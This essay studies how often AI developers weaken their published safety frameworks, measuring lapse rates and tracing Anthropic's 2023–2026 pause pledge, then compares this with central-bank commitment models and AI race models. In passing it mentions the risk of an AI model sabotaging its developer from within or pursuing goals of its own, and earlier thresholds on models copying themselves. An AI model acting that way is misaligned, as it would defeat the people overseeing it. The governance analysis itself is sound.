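A Claude model did the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest, which led to one correction. Three fresh runs of the model repeated all the coding without access to the earlier codes.

Zhu reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha (unrelated to the lapse rate α), which is 0 when coders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement among the three runs was at least 0.92 on whether a change was material, at least 0.90 on what had happened to the commitment, and 0.86 on whether the developer had announced it. But the runs often disagreed with Zhu about announcements. Zhu therefore re-examined 249 disputed entries, had new instances of the model code them blind, and changed 125 announcement codes, mostly from silent to partially announced. These changes lowered the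 lenient silent rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. Their agreement with Zhu was at least 0.92 on material changes and outcomes, but only about 0.6 on announcements, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff considers the minimum for even tentative conclusions. The high agreement on changes and outcomes is reassuring, because the lapse rate depends on how many commitments developers weakened. The figures on silence are less reliable, especially the lenient one.

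Zhu was the only human coder, and also wrote the codebook and settled the disputes. The coding models all belong to one family, so they could share the same misreadings. Their maker, Anthropic, is also one of the companies in the study, though its 2026 rewrite still has one of the highest weakening shares. The 75% figure also counts as weakenings 54 changes that went in both directions. Without them, it would be 70%.

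Also, nobody has coded safety standards in other industries in the same way, so we can't tell whether 64% is high or low for a document of this kind.

### Three developers' lapse rates

Zhu gives the dates of every version:

| Developer | Versions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 (September 19, 2023), 2.0 (October 15, 2024), 2.1 (March 31, 2025), 2.2 (May 14, 2025), 3.0 (February 24, 2026), 3.1 (April 2, 2026), 3.2 (April 29, 2026), 3.3 (May 26, 2026), 3.4 (July 8, 2026) |
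| OpenAI | Beta (December 18, 2023), 2 (April 15, 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 (May 17, 2024), 2.0 (February 4, 2025), 3.0 (September 22, 2025), 3.1 (April 17, 2026) |

The simplest estimate divides the number of full rewrites by the number of months. Anthropic calls version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite", and version 2.0 was arguably another, since it redefined the policy's safety levels and replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2, 2026, so the count should run to that date, which gives two rewrites in 38 months, or about 5% a month. Stopping at the release of version 3.4 gives about 34 months and a rate of 6%, but leaves out the months since then without a revision.

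Two events are too few for a precise estimate. If rewrites happen at random at a steady rate, the usual 95% interval for a count of two is 0.24 to 7.2 expected events. Anthropic's monthly rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.6% to 19%, and the average life of its policy from five months to thirteen years.

| Developer | Period | Rewrites | Monthly rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 38 months to December 2026 | 2 | 5% | 0.6% to 19% |
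| OpenAI | 32 months to September 2026 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 28 months to September 2026 | 2 | 7% | 0.9% to 26% |

OpenAI was rewriting its 2025 text in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On September 1, OpenAI was still applying the framework's existing Critical threshold to Astra, so the count ends on that date with one rewrite. Including the announced rewrite would double the rate. For DeepMind, the table counts versions 2.0 and 3.0.

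Pooling the figures requires assuming that all three developers have the same rate. Five rewrites in 98 months is again 5% a month, with an interval from 1.7% to 12%. That is about 15% a quarter, close to the Fed's 19%, but the interval is far too wide to tell whether the developers or the Fed are more reliable.

The result also depends on what counts as a rewrite. According to GovAI, the main elements of Anthropic's first policy carried over into every version until 3.0. On that view there has been only one rewrite, and the rate is below 3% a month. If every numbered revision counts, there have been eight, and the rate is 21% a month.

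Counting commitments avoids this problem. If a share k of a developer's commitments are still at least as strong after m months, the monthly lapse rate is 1 − k^(1/m). Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 47 of 73 commitments between versions 1.0 and 2.0, which were 12.9 months apart. So k is 26/73, or 36%, and the rate is about 8% a month.

| Revision | Months | Weakened, removed or relocated | Monthly rate |
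|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 12.9 | 47 of 73 (64%) | 8% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 9.4 | 56 of 69 (81%) | 16% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 15.9 | 30 of 41 (73%) | 8% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 7.6 | 17 of 33 (52%) | 9% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6.8 | 6 of 39 (15%) | 2% |

The 16% for Anthropic's second rewrite is probably too high, because the period starts at version 2.2, a minor revision in which Anthropic amended a footnote. Most of the commitments in that version presumably dated from version 2.0 or earlier. Starting at version 2.0 lengthens the period to 16 months and lowers the rate to 10%.

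A similar bias affects every row, because each period ends on the day of a revision and leaves out the time the newest text has lasted. OpenAI's 2025 text was still in use more than 16 months after it appeared. Including those months halves OpenAI's rate to 4%. Anthropic's rate over its whole record to December 2026 is about 7%, or slightly more if the small updates that Zhu didn't trace weakened anything.

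These figures only look more precise than the ones based on rewrites. Treating Anthropic's first 73 commitments as separate experiments would give a narrow interval of 6% to 10% a month. But all 73 came up for revision on the same day, so they are closer to one observation than to 73.

### Do rules lapse at a steady rate?

If each of those 73 commitments had lapsed independently at 8% a month, Anthropic would have weakened five or six in the first month, with about a 0.3% chance of weakening none. Instead, it left the whole policy unchanged for almost thirteen months and then weakened 47 commitments at once.

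xAI's record is useful here because Zhu traced every one of its revisions. xAI weakened 1 of 42 commitments in a ten-day update to its first draft, 17 of 42 over the next six months, 1 of 43 over the four months after that, and then 24 of 48 over another six months.

This clustering fits the quasi-commitment model, in which a new plan replaces the whole old plan. The new plan can still include old rules that look best. Anthropic kept 16 commitments unchanged and strengthened 10 in its first rewrite, then kept 9 unchanged and strengthened 4 in its second.

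Clustering also changes the forecast for a single rule. If the risk of weakening were a steady 7% a month, a commitment in Anthropic's policy would have an 18% chance of lasting two years without being weakened. A better forecast uses the chance of a rewrite, about 5% a month, and the share of commitments each rewrite has weakened, about 73% on average. Multiplying these gives a risk of just under 4% a month and a 40% chance of lasting two years. This is higher than 18% mainly because the policy may not be rewritten at all in that time. The estimate is still very uncertain, ranging from 4% to 90% across Anthropic's interval for the rewrite rate.

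It's harder to say whether the rewrites come at a steady rate, because the record so far is consistent with almost any pattern. Anthropic's first policy lasted 13 months before a rewrite, the second lasted 16, and the third had lasted 9 by December 2026.

The smaller revisions do look unevenly spaced. Five of Anthropic's eight revisions took effect within 134 days in 2026. If eight revisions fell at random over the 1,170 days from September 2023 to December 2026, the chance of at least five falling that close together would be about 3%. In the basic model, a new plan is no more likely to lapse than an old one, but here a new plan needed several revisions soon after publication. Those revisions may have been fairly small. When Zhu traced the update from 3.0 to 3.1 as a check, 56 of 61 commitments were unchanged, four were weaker and one was new.

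The repairs also concentrated on particular rules. Anthropic revised the automated-research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May. This pattern is equally consistent with temptation growing as a trigger approaches and with people discovering the flaws in a definition only when they have to apply it, and Anthropic wrote that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In either case, an average rate across all commitments is probably too low for the few rules that are about to bind.

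### A weakened commitment is not always a broken one

A developer breaks a commitment when it acts against the text in force, and weakens one when it changes the text. Meta's first framework ruled out releasing a high-risk model. Since April 2026, Meta may deploy such a model if it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. If Meta released no high-risk model while the first text applied, it didn't break its commitment, but people who had counted on it to hold such models back could no longer do so.

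Some of the changes Zhu counts as weakenings would worry few people. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits out of its main policy, but still says in a separate compliance document that it tests its security controls regularly and has them independently reviewed.

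Other changes may be corrections. Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In 2024, Anthropic concluded that the capabilities it had specified didn't call for those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further tests. A coder comparing the two texts can tell that the consequence is milder, but not whether Anthropic had learned something or given in to temptation.

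None of this affects the quasi-commitment model, in which a plan lapses whenever its author replaces it, whatever the reason. The weakening counts are therefore a reasonable guide to how long people can rely on a text, but they would greatly overestimate how often developers break their promises.

They also give every commitment equal weight. About a quarter of the material changes Zhu found concerned either triggers and thresholds (69) or the consequences of a test result (60). Someone relying on a developer to delay a dangerous model should look mainly at these changes, and care less about changes to committees and test methods.

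Comparing texts can also miss lapses. If a developer stops following a rule but leaves it in the document, Zhu's method counts the rule as kept. Debortoli and Lakdawala avoid this problem because they use only economic data, not the Fed's announcements. Nobody has comparable data on AI developers' internal behavior.

### When people don't notice

Silent revisions undermine the quasi-commitment model's assumption that everyone sees when a plan lapses.

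Suppose a developer has a 4% chance each month of weakening a typical commitment, as in the two-step estimate for Anthropic. Someone who relies on the developer's own accounts and learns of only 30% of weakenings would put the rate at 1.2% a month. They would then give the commitment a 75% chance of lasting two years, when the true chance is 38%.

This also means a developer loses less by revising a rule. If people don't notice the change, the developer can still benefit from the old promise without having to keep it, which isn't possible in the basic model.

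Even a silent revision is public, however, and anyone can compare the new text with the old. Anthropic publishes redlines for most of its revisions, though not for its two rewrites. According to Zhu, a nonprofit called The Midas Project logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. So a rival's policy team or a specialist may know the lapse rate quite well while job applicants and customers greatly underestimate it. The model, by contrast, has a single public with a single estimate.

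Comparing texts is harder when a developer replaces a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most fixed typing errors or links, but in March 2025 Meta made two material changes to a document that it still labelled version 1.1. The new text no longer covered models that merely matched the most advanced ones, and it changed the condition for withholding a release.

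## Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

The average lapse rate for a whole document is a poor guide to whether any single rule in it will last. The rule with the fullest record is Anthropic's promise to stop making its models more capable if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic kept that promise in its policy through three revisions and dropped it in the fourth, after 29 months.

### The promise of 2023

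Anthropic's first policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories follow when handling dangerous organisms. The company's models at the time needed only ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 once it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale "outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for the corresponding level. Scaling meant making models more capable, through more computing power or better algorithms.

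The company also set out what it would do when a model passed the tests for the next level. If the safeguards were ready, it would turn them on and continue training. If not, it would stop training and investigate. If the tests had been too cautious, it could write better ones, update the policy and resume. But if the model was close to the next level, training had to wait until Anthropic had defined that level and put the security measures for it in place. If the model was already past that level, staff would lock down the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and executives would decide whether to delete them.

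Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, which would have reduced the temptation to avoid one. In a footnote, it also said it would not relax a model's safety level just because other companies' models were equally dangerous, since that could start a "race to the bottom". The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and even then Anthropic would consult governments first.

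In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement written for the British government's work on such policies, Anthropic called the pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy and said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally". The Board could amend the pledge from the start, but Anthropic had told readers to expect mostly incremental updates. These statements gave readers reason to rely on the pledge in 2023.

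### October 2024: small misses and a wider exit

The pledge had hardly been tested by the time of the first revision, because Anthropic judged that none of its models had yet reached a dangerous threshold. With the revision, Anthropic disclosed four shortfalls. Three were the late test round, the missing techniques and the unmeasured safety margin. The fourth was that it had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without amending the policy, although an ambiguous passage may have required an amendment. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way of tracking whether it followed them.

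The new text lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, so that teams would have less reason to rush. Anthropic also stopped asking the Board to approve specific tests in advance, because the best tests changed too quickly. Instead, it required staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. These changes look like lessons from experience. Anthropic also disclosed that one round of tests had been three days late, which nobody outside the company would otherwise have noticed.

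The second version of the policy kept the pledge but widened the exceptions to it. GovAI points out that Anthropic might lower its safeguards under this version if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the conditions that the rival had to pose a serious risk to the world and that Anthropic's own addition to that risk had to be small. Anthropic would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

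A year earlier, Anthropic had refused to use other developers' models as an excuse for its own. Under the revision, a single careless competitor near the threshold could be enough to release Anthropic from its pledge. This change probably affected the pledge more than any other in the revision, yet Anthropic left it out of the changelog's list of most notable changes and gave no reason for it there.

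### Spring 2025: two edits before the first real test

By early 2025, Anthropic expected that a model might soon need ASL-3. In 2023 it had promised to define each level before reaching the one below, so that it would always know what it was pausing for. It therefore had to define ASL-4 by the time a model reached ASL-3. On March 31, 2025, it dropped that promise. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities do not come grouped in levels, and promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In its online log for that day, the company mentioned the new promise but not that it had dropped the old one.

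*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article from that spring, objected that the company was treating a model as ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4. The objection is only partly right, because the March revision did describe capabilities that would call for more than ASL-3, such as substantial help to a state weapons programme, and Anthropic checked that its next model did not need ASL-4. But GovAI found that the company never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards. A promise to pause until safeguards are ready is hard to enforce, or even to plan for, if nobody has specified them.

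The second edit took effect on May 14, 2025, and concerned theft of the weights. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded from its scope only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so Anthropic arguably had to guard against its other employees. The edit added a footnote that excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, on May 22, Anthropic announced ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. Crouse (2025) confirms the date in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under the standard, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

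Anthropic's reason was that insiders were not the main danger. It expected harm from biological and chemical weapons to come from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and thought they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft. With automated research, it worried about an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which requires no theft. This is a reasonable argument about likelihoods, but one disloyal employee could also put an unguarded model in many hands by stealing it and sharing copies.

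The timing is harder to dismiss, because if Anthropic's security had clearly met the old standard, it had little need to change the wording in the week before applying it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls that people disagreed about what the standard meant. Some believed it required that even skilled employees with authorised access be unable to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. On that reading, the edit spared Anthropic from choosing between delaying Opus 4 and breaking its own rule. Others had always understood the standard less strictly, and for them the edit only settled an ambiguity.

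Anthropic did a lot of work to meet the ASL-3 standard. *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the system, which slows the theft of files as large as the weights. It also lists protection against sophisticated insiders as something the company still had to improve. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed these protections. But its policy required ASL-3 unless the company could show that a model was well below the threshold, and by Karnofsky's account the company could no longer show this.

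### February 2026: the pledge goes

Anthropic had met the ASL-3 requirements alone and without an unreasonable burden, but the requirements at the next thresholds threatened to be far more demanding. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of models crossing those thresholds within two years. People generally took the old policy to mean that the company would then have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, "potentially for years", or prioritising security so heavily that it amounted to a pause. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and likely to need government help.

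Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. According to GovAI, the old policy set a high level of safeguards that Anthropic could lower if rivals were careless, while the new one sets a lower level that Anthropic will raise if it has a clear lead or if rivals are careful.

Anthropic presented this mainly as a collective action problem, in which a company that stops alone lets less careful ones set the pace and loses its chance to do useful safety research. One executive told *TIME*, as Semafor reported, that it made no sense to commit unilaterally "if competitors are blazing ahead".

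The company had also found its thresholds much harder to measure than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high, and stronger models were available by the time slower studies ended. Anthropic had originally hoped to persuade other companies and governments to act by showing that a model had crossed a threshold, but ambiguous evidence would not persuade them.

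Karnofsky also says he felt pressure to find that no model had crossed one of the higher thresholds and that safeguards were on track. He thought that declaring a threshold crossed would have done the public little good. Two weeks before rewriting its policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the old thresholds, the ability to fully do the job of an entry-level researcher. It admitted in the same note that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". The note gives no reason to think the finding was wrong, but it was the kind of close call that Karnofsky worried about.

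Anthropic considered the easier option of defining the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards so loosely that it could meet them, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Karnofsky also considered keeping the pledge and invoking the escape clause when it was needed. He thought other developers would learn from this that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient, and that hardly anyone would be alarmed.

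### Was it a broken promise?

In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader, aysja, argued that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but not to remove the if-then commitments altogether. Aysja said that many had relied on the pledge, even in choosing careers, so dropping it broke a meaningful promise. Karnofsky replied that anyone should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. He suspected there was some truth in the claims about reliance, but was surprised by how few people could say who had promised what and who had acted on it.

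Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Some had said they were ready to pause if they couldn't keep out state-backed hackers. He exempted Karnofsky, whom he remembered as more careful. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose replies thezvi reproduces, conceded that staff, himself included, had presented the commitments as more ironclad than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement". Thomas also agreed that the policy had played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety, but he thought the vaguer impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more.

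These admissions make it hard to deny that people relied on the pledge, although nobody has measured how many did. Karnofsky calls the pledge an "implied" commitment, but this understates the 2023 text, in which Anthropic wrote "We commit to pause training" and said the pause would come before a model outgrew its security measures. He does accept that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave.

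Part of the quarrel is about what counts as a clear promise. In 2023, a critic complained that the policy didn't say when Anthropic would pause, and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were "very clear". Habryka now replies that the condition that mattered was whether the company's leaders still wanted to pause, since they could rewrite the policy if they didn't. Hubinger says he claimed only that the lines were clear, not that they would stay the same. Both have a point, because a rule with a precise trigger can still be easy to revise. The 2023 policy had a fairly precise trigger, and many readers took that as evidence that the rule would be hard to change.

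Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance, accused Anthropic of using the pledge to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas disagreed, saying the aim had been to get such commitments into law by showing that they worked. In Anthropic's favor, California, New York and the EU now require developers to publish frameworks. But those laws don't require anyone to pause, and Karnofsky says that regulation of that kind never came close to being enacted. It is plausible that legislators held back because they trusted the pledge, though there is little direct evidence of this so far. If they did, they lost a chance to regulate strictly that they can't easily get back.

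The critics' most damaging charge is about timing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for decades, wrote that as far as he could recall, AI companies that promise to later do something safe and expensive always renege "as soon as the bill comes due", with one exception. Karnofsky replies that he began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened, and would have liked it sooner. He didn't think current models posed a high risk, and he feared that a last-minute change would send a much worse signal. Even thezvi, who thinks Anthropic broke important promises, is glad that it admitted this before a pause was required.

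That year of discussion was internal, though, and Anthropic announced the change publicly only on the day it took effect. The early start also does not rule out temptation as a motive, because by early 2025 the company could already foresee the burden of keeping its pledge. As one commenter pointed out, Karnofsky has a financial interest in Anthropic through his wife, so his account of the motives is stronger where others support it. Thomas supports him on the dates, recalling early discussion of a similar policy in January 2025 and saying that staff had been able to read drafts close to the final text for at least three months.

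Those dates also weaken the explanation that Pentagon pressure on the company led to the rewrite, a connection Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* made. Their dispute can't have started a project that was already a year old, but it could have affected when the Board approved the text, which thezvi had heard happened only "very recently".

Chris Painter, the director of METR, told *TIME* he worried that without sharp thresholds, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Anthropic's substitute, which Painter liked, is a regular Risk Report in which it has to acknowledge significant risks. GovAI doubts that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending the release would cause nearly as much of a stir as a pause.

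### GovAI's mixed reading

GovAI was at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive after studying it more closely. It still thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But it had never thought the company was likely to pause, and the escape clause had already made the pledge conditional.

GovAI saw three options for Anthropic. The company could pause and fall behind. It could keep the pledge and invoke the escape clause, which would give it an incentive to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the pledge openly and offer more transparency in return. GovAI preferred the third option.

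In terms of the quasi-commitment model, GovAI had already given the pledge a low chance of being kept once the conditions for a pause were met. Removing the pledge changed little for anyone who shared that estimate, because they had not been counting on it. People who had believed Anthropic's staff lost the most.

GovAI also complained that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation that would solve it. It thought Anthropic was doing less than Anthropic's own argument called for. Karnofsky's response to similar complaints was that the new policy is itself such an effort, because it sets out what the whole industry should do and helps build up outside reviewers. GovAI gave Anthropic some credit for this, but thought it could have kept more promises that don't depend on rivals. For example, it could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its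 safety goals, or required the Board to sign off on the release of its most capable models.

Habryka, one of the sharpest critics, agrees that Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he calls "obviously unworkable" and thinks it should never have published. The two sides therefore disagree less than their tone suggests about whether Anthropic should pause alone because of its 2023 pledge. They still disagree about how much trust it should lose for having pledged to do so. In the model, that loss of trust is the penalty for revising a rule. If readers accept each rewrite purely on its merits, as Karnofsky would like, the penalty for the next one falls.

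### What Anthropic kept

The ASL-3 safeguards survived. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to maintain or improve them whatever its rivals do, and GovAI confirms that it lowered none of its existing protections. The filters that screen conversations for weapons-related content use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests, and many departments have to cooperate to keep them running. But Anthropic had already paid to build the safeguards, and outsiders could easily have condemned their removal.

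Anthropic also kept a newer promise. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it said it would write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Such a report examines whether a model might pursue goals of its own against the company's wishes, and what would stop it. Anthropic published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026. This is modest evidence because it is only one report on one model, and the report required staff time and some candour but no delay.

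Both cases show how Anthropic handled doubt when caution was manageable. It couldn't tell whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, so it applied ASL-3. It had difficulty ruling out that Opus 4.6 had reached the research threshold, so it published much of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required. Taking the same approach to the higher thresholds could have meant stopping for years because of a doubt, and Anthropic changed the rule instead.

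The company can still choose to pause, as it made explicit in April 2026. It delayed a model by six weeks that November (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), but choosing to delay that model did not restore the pledge.

### Temptation, learning or a changed world

Each change has a most likely explanation, and in most cases Anthropic holds evidence that could overturn it.

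| Change | Most likely explanation | Evidence that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: six months between evaluations | Better knowledge | Whether the later rounds of tests were more thorough |
| October 2024: wider escape clause | Unclear, since Anthropic gave no reason | Drafts showing whether it had a particular rival in mind |
| March 2025: no promise to define the next level first | Better knowledge, with some temptation because the deadline was close | Whether anyone had tried to write the ASL-4 safeguards, and how expensive they looked |
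| May 2025: more insiders excluded | Temptation, or an ambiguity that became urgent | A security assessment from before May 14, measured against the old wording |
| February 2026: pledge removed | A mixture of all three | Early drafts, financial plans and later behaviour |

A changed environment explains the last revision less well than Anthropic's public case suggests. The political climate had become less friendly to regulation, but Karnofsky says this was already known and did not prompt the revision. Competition was not new either. In 2023 Anthropic had considered dangerous models from rivals and declined to treat them as an excuse. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, says the company "misjudged what the environment would look like", which is closer to discovering a wrong forecast than to responding to a changed environment.

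Better knowledge explains more of the change. Anthropic did discover that its thresholds were blurred, and it spent heavily trying to sharpen them. But blurred thresholds alone didn't require it to give up pausing. It could have kept a cautious default, as it did with ASL-3, and paused whenever it couldn't show that the risk was low. It ruled this out because of what it expected to lose by pausing. It's difficult to explain why Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards but dropped the pause unless temptation played a large part.

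Temptation in this sense doesn't require bad faith. Karnofsky thinks that a unilateral pause would probably have been bad for the world as well as for Anthropic, and that the company should never have seemed to promise one. If he is right, the pledge was a mistake from the start, and removing it corrected that mistake. The other possibility is that the pledge was worth making in 2023, because it attracted staff and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to publish frameworks within months, and became a burden only when it was about to constrain Anthropic. That would be time inconsistency almost exactly as Kydland and Prescott described it. Anthropic credits its policy with influencing those companies, but nobody knows whether a policy without the pledge would have influenced them as much.

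Anthropic's financial planning and future conduct could help distinguish these accounts. If the company had arranged its finances to survive a long pause, as it promised in 2023, and still concluded that pausing was unwise, that would support the learning account. If it never made such plans, it probably never expected to keep the pledge if that meant a long pause. A company that dropped the pledge because of its environment should be willing to restore it if regulation arrives or rivals become more careful.

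Both sides can cite an event from November 2026, when Anthropic declared that it had met the current version of its automated-research threshold, less than nine months after dropping the pledge. GovAI notes that version 3.0 took this threshold's definition from the highest research threshold in the old policy, which Karnofsky had expected to force a pause or slowdown. Anthropic has edited the definition since February, so the old rule might not have applied on the same day. Critics can still say that the pledge disappeared shortly before it would have started to bind. Karnofsky can say that Anthropic made the declaration once doing so no longer meant stopping work, as he would expect if the old requirement had been distorting the company's judgement.

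## Where an AI developer differs from a central bank

Schaumburg and Tambalotti applied the quasi-commitment model to a central bank, which has a legal monopoly, a public that constantly acts on its expectations, and a new temptation to break its promises every few months. An AI developer has none of these, so a lapse rate that would make a central bank fairly credible can leave a safety rule nearly useless.

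| What the model assumes about a central bank | What is different for an AI developer | Effect on how long a rule lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome depends directly on what the public expects | Only certain groups act on the pledge | Usually shorter, because doubt does the developer less harm |
| No competitor gains when the bank keeps its word | Rivals can take the lead | Shorter, unless rivals hold back too |
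| A promise pays off within a few quarters | A rule may demand nothing for years | The lapse rate is the same, but fewer rules survive until people need them |
| Everyone sees whether the plan continues | The developer interprets its own rule | The text lasts longer than the protection |
| Everyone knows how the economy works | Developers keep learning that their rules are wrong | Shorter, sometimes for good reasons |
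| The bank will need trust for ever | There are few triggers, and the harm may be permanent | Shorter, because future trust is worth less |
| Everyone knows the lapse rate | Credibility has no market price | Unclear, because every estimate is less certain |

### Who acts on the pledge

Public doubt hurts a central bank immediately. In the basic model, if people expect inflation to be one point higher next quarter, inflation rises by 0.99 points today at any given level of output, before the bank has done anything wrong. But an AI model that could help someone build a weapon is equally dangerous whether or not the public expects its developer to hold it back. For safety rules, expectations matter only if they change what particular people do.

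| Group | What it may do because of the pledge | What it can still withdraw after a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits | Take a job, or stay in one | Future work, but not the years already spent |
| Customers | Build products on the developer's models | Future orders, though many would rather have the new model sooner |
| Regulators and legislators | Hold off on stricter rules | Their patience, but a new law can take years |
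| Rivals | Slow down, or publish a similar rule | Their own restraint, at once |

The evidence that these groups respond is uneven. Regulators read the documents, and Zhu notes that the EU's code of practice gives signatories five business days to submit each update. It is harder to know whether any legislator held back because of a pledge. Staff care about the pace of development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites a July 2026 statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to support work on tools for slowing development. But the statement doesn't show that staff choose employers for their safety rules.

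To see what remains of time inconsistency if nobody acts on a pledge, suppose a rule will eventually require a delay that sets the developer back by 10, and the developer values the extra safety at 4. If the pledge first attracts good recruits and leads to lighter regulation, together worth 8, then making and keeping it is worth 8 + 4 − 10 = 2. When the trigger arrives, the developer already has the 8, and the delay is worth 4 − 10 = −6, so it is tempted to drop the rule.

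If nobody acts on the pledge, the delay is worth −6 to the developer on both dates. The developer never had a reason to follow the rule, so dropping it isn't time-inconsistent. If the developer valued the extra safety at 12 instead, it would delay the model with or without a pledge. A rule that nobody relies on can therefore last a long time, but only if the developer would want to do what it requires anyway.

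When people rely on a rule, an assessor should count toward C, the cost of revising, only what those people could still withdraw after a lapse, which is often much less than they originally gave. Customers may even reduce C, because dropping a rule that delays a model gives them the model sooner.

### A rival that keeps going

A developer that delays a model may lose customers, staff and its technical lead to a rival, whereas a central bank that keeps inflation low has no rival that could take over its country's monetary policy. The developer's temptation G therefore includes whatever it would lose to rivals. Several economists have modelled this race, and they disagree about whether developers can keep restraining themselves in it.

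Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives some of the most pessimistic numbers. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but each lab's research adds to a danger that would ruin all three. Gan asks how much a month of delay has to reduce the total danger (the sum of the monthly risks) before a lab will accept it. If one rule binds all three labs, the answer is 0.25%, the monthly discount rate. A lab that chooses for itself requires

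3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

The discount rate is multiplied by three because each lab bears only a third of the danger it creates. The rest of the expression comes from the prize. The 0.075 is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds against a rival, the 2 is the number of rivals, and the 0.5 is the prize's share of the industry's value.

In the main scenario, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that beats top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, this takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the other two cut their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. But by Gan's formula, the slower lab's chance of winning the prize drops from one in three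 to about one in a hundred.

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. The same model implies that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. Starting from a 25% risk lowers the 8.3% requirement to 1.7%. A more serious limitation is that each lab picks one pace and keeps it, so the model excludes the main thing that could make a voluntary pledge hold, which is a lab's ability to speed up in response to a rival that cheats.

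Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time and watch each other's progress. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the leading firm stays level with safety research, but if it gets ahead, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm's profits grow at rate a with its own capability and shrink at rate b with its rival's. The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race:

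| Danger from racing | With g = ½, a = 2, b = 1 | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent restraint |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Either, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
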